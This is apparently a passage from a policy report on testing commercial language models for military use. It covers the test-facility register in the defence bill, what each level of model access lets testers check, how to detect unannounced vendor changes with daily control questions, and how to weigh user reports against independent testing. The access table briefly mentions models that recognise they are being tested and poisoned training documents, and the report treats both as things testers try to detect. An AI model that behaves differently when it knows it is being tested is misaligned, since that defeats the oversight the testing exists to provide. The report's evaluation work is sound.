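Congress may change some of this in its next defence act. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

A subcommittee draft for the House bill, published by the House Armed Services Committee, would create a central register of places that can test weapons and new technology, including universities, nonprofits and companies. It would also let the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which manages test ranges and equipment, set up regional hubs. A register would help an agency find a cleared laboratory with enough computers to run a large model, but it wouldn't determine who chooses the test tasks or guarantee anyone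 access to a model's weights.

### Getting access to the model

An Army tester can take apart a truck that the Army has bought. With a commercial language model, the department often buys only the right to send questions and receive answers. The level of access determines what testers can find out:

| Access | What testers can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Measure failure rates and run trials with staffs | Confirm which version answered |
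| A fixed version on government servers | Also repeat tests, check file codes and keep the questions private | Examine the model's internal activity, if the weights stay locked |
| The weights | Also look for signs that the model recognises a test, and retrain copies to see what breaks | Find out whether it has seen the test questions |
| The weights and training data | Also search the data for test questions and poisoned documents | Predict every answer |

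Companies have good reason to guard their models' weights, which cost a great deal to produce and would let a thief run the model without the company's safeguards. Testers can do most of an operational test without the weights. In a brigade trial, they can measure the errors that reach the commander using only ordinary access to the model, as long as the version stays fixed. If the department fine-tunes a model with public weights, testers can have almost everything except the original training data.

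Access has become harder to negotiate because there are more suppliers. In May 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the number of companies authorised to supply frontier models to the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. Testers may now need to agree terms with each of them. Those terms are easiest to obtain before the contract is signed, when a company that refuses can still lose the sale.

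Contracts also determine who may use the data that a system produces. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because it never secured the rights. Testers could have the same problem. Logs of officers' questions and corrections are the best source for an operational profile, but a headquarters can't give testers logs it doesn't control.

The most awkward problem is that a hosted model can change during or after a test. A company engineer may compress the weights to save money, tighten a filter or rewrite an instruction without meaning to mislead anyone, and testers who reach the model over a network may not notice. The company might also send some requests to a new version and others to the old one, so testers and officers could be using different models at the same time.

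Testers can look for such changes by asking the same control questions every day. Suppose they ask 200, and an unchanged model gives a substantively different answer from its earlier one on 4 percent of them, or about eight a day. If they raise the alarm at 16 or more differences, chance alone will trigger it on about 0.7 percent of days. An update that raises the rate to 12 percent has a 97 percent chance of triggering the alarm on the first day. An update that raises it only to 6 percent has about a 15 percent chance, so a modest change could go unnoticed for days.

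The control questions should go through ordinary users' accounts, to catch differences in routing, and shouldn't come from the independent test set, because the company will see them. Even then, a better safeguard is to run a fixed copy of the model on a government network that the company can't reach remotely, where an administrator has to install each update and can record it, and to keep the control questions as a backstop. The President's 2026 memorandum already requires agencies to prevent "material" changes without approval. A contract could define "material" as any change to the weights, instructions, filters or settings, and require the company to keep the tested version available until testers have finished with its successor.

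### User feedback or independent testing?

Hegseth's case for speed applies to testers as well as paperwork. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, thousands of users will find faults sooner than a few dozen testers will, partly because users work on real tasks that no scenario writer can fully imitate.

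Supporters of independent testing reply that users can't report an error they haven't noticed. They also say testing doesn't have to cause delay. A defence official told CNN (2025) that it was "much cheaper and faster" to find problems early, and that the directorate did not intend to slow the program it was discussing.

Each side is right about a different kind of fault. Suppose a headquarters gives a model 10,000 tasks a month, and testers have a set of 600 tasks that experts grade. One fault cuts off an answer in mid-sentence, and users report it four times in five. Another puts a plausible wrong date in a summary, and users report it only once in 50 times:

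| Fault | How often it occurs | Failures in a month of use | Reports from users | Failures expected in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer cut off | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Plausible wrong date | 1 in 100 tasks | 100 | 2 | 6 |

Users are much better than the test at finding the cut-off answers, because the test has only about a 26 percent chance of including even one. Two scattered complaints about wrong dates would look like bad luck, even though 98 wrong dates had gone into the month's work, but six wrong dates in 600 test tasks would give the testers good reason to investigate.

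The share of serious errors that users report is therefore the most useful number for settling the dispute, and a headquarters could measure it. Independent experts would grade a random 500 of the month's 10,000 outputs without seeing the users' complaints, then check which of the serious errors they found had been reported. If they found 20 serious errors and users had reported three of them, the reporting rate would be 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 38 percent. Even at the top of that range, most serious errors would go unreported. If users had reported 17 of the 20 within a day or two, there would be a strong case for fielding first and fixing later on that kind of task.

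The department would also need to measure the effect of delaying a release for testing. It could randomly choose half of a group of brigades to receive a new version immediately, and give it to the other half after a test. Experts would then count the serious errors in both halves over the same months, including those the old version made while the second half waited. If early release produced fewer serious errors overall, and none of them disastrous, the testers should not delay releases for that use. The result will probably differ between drafting messages and assessing enemy intentions.

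Some of the evidence may already exist. The Iran campaign produced thousands of machine-assisted decisions, and investigators could compare a sample of them with what the forces later learned about the targets. They would need the original outputs, the version that produced each one, and a record of what the operators changed before they acted. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers have written to defence officials about possible faulty operations involving AI.
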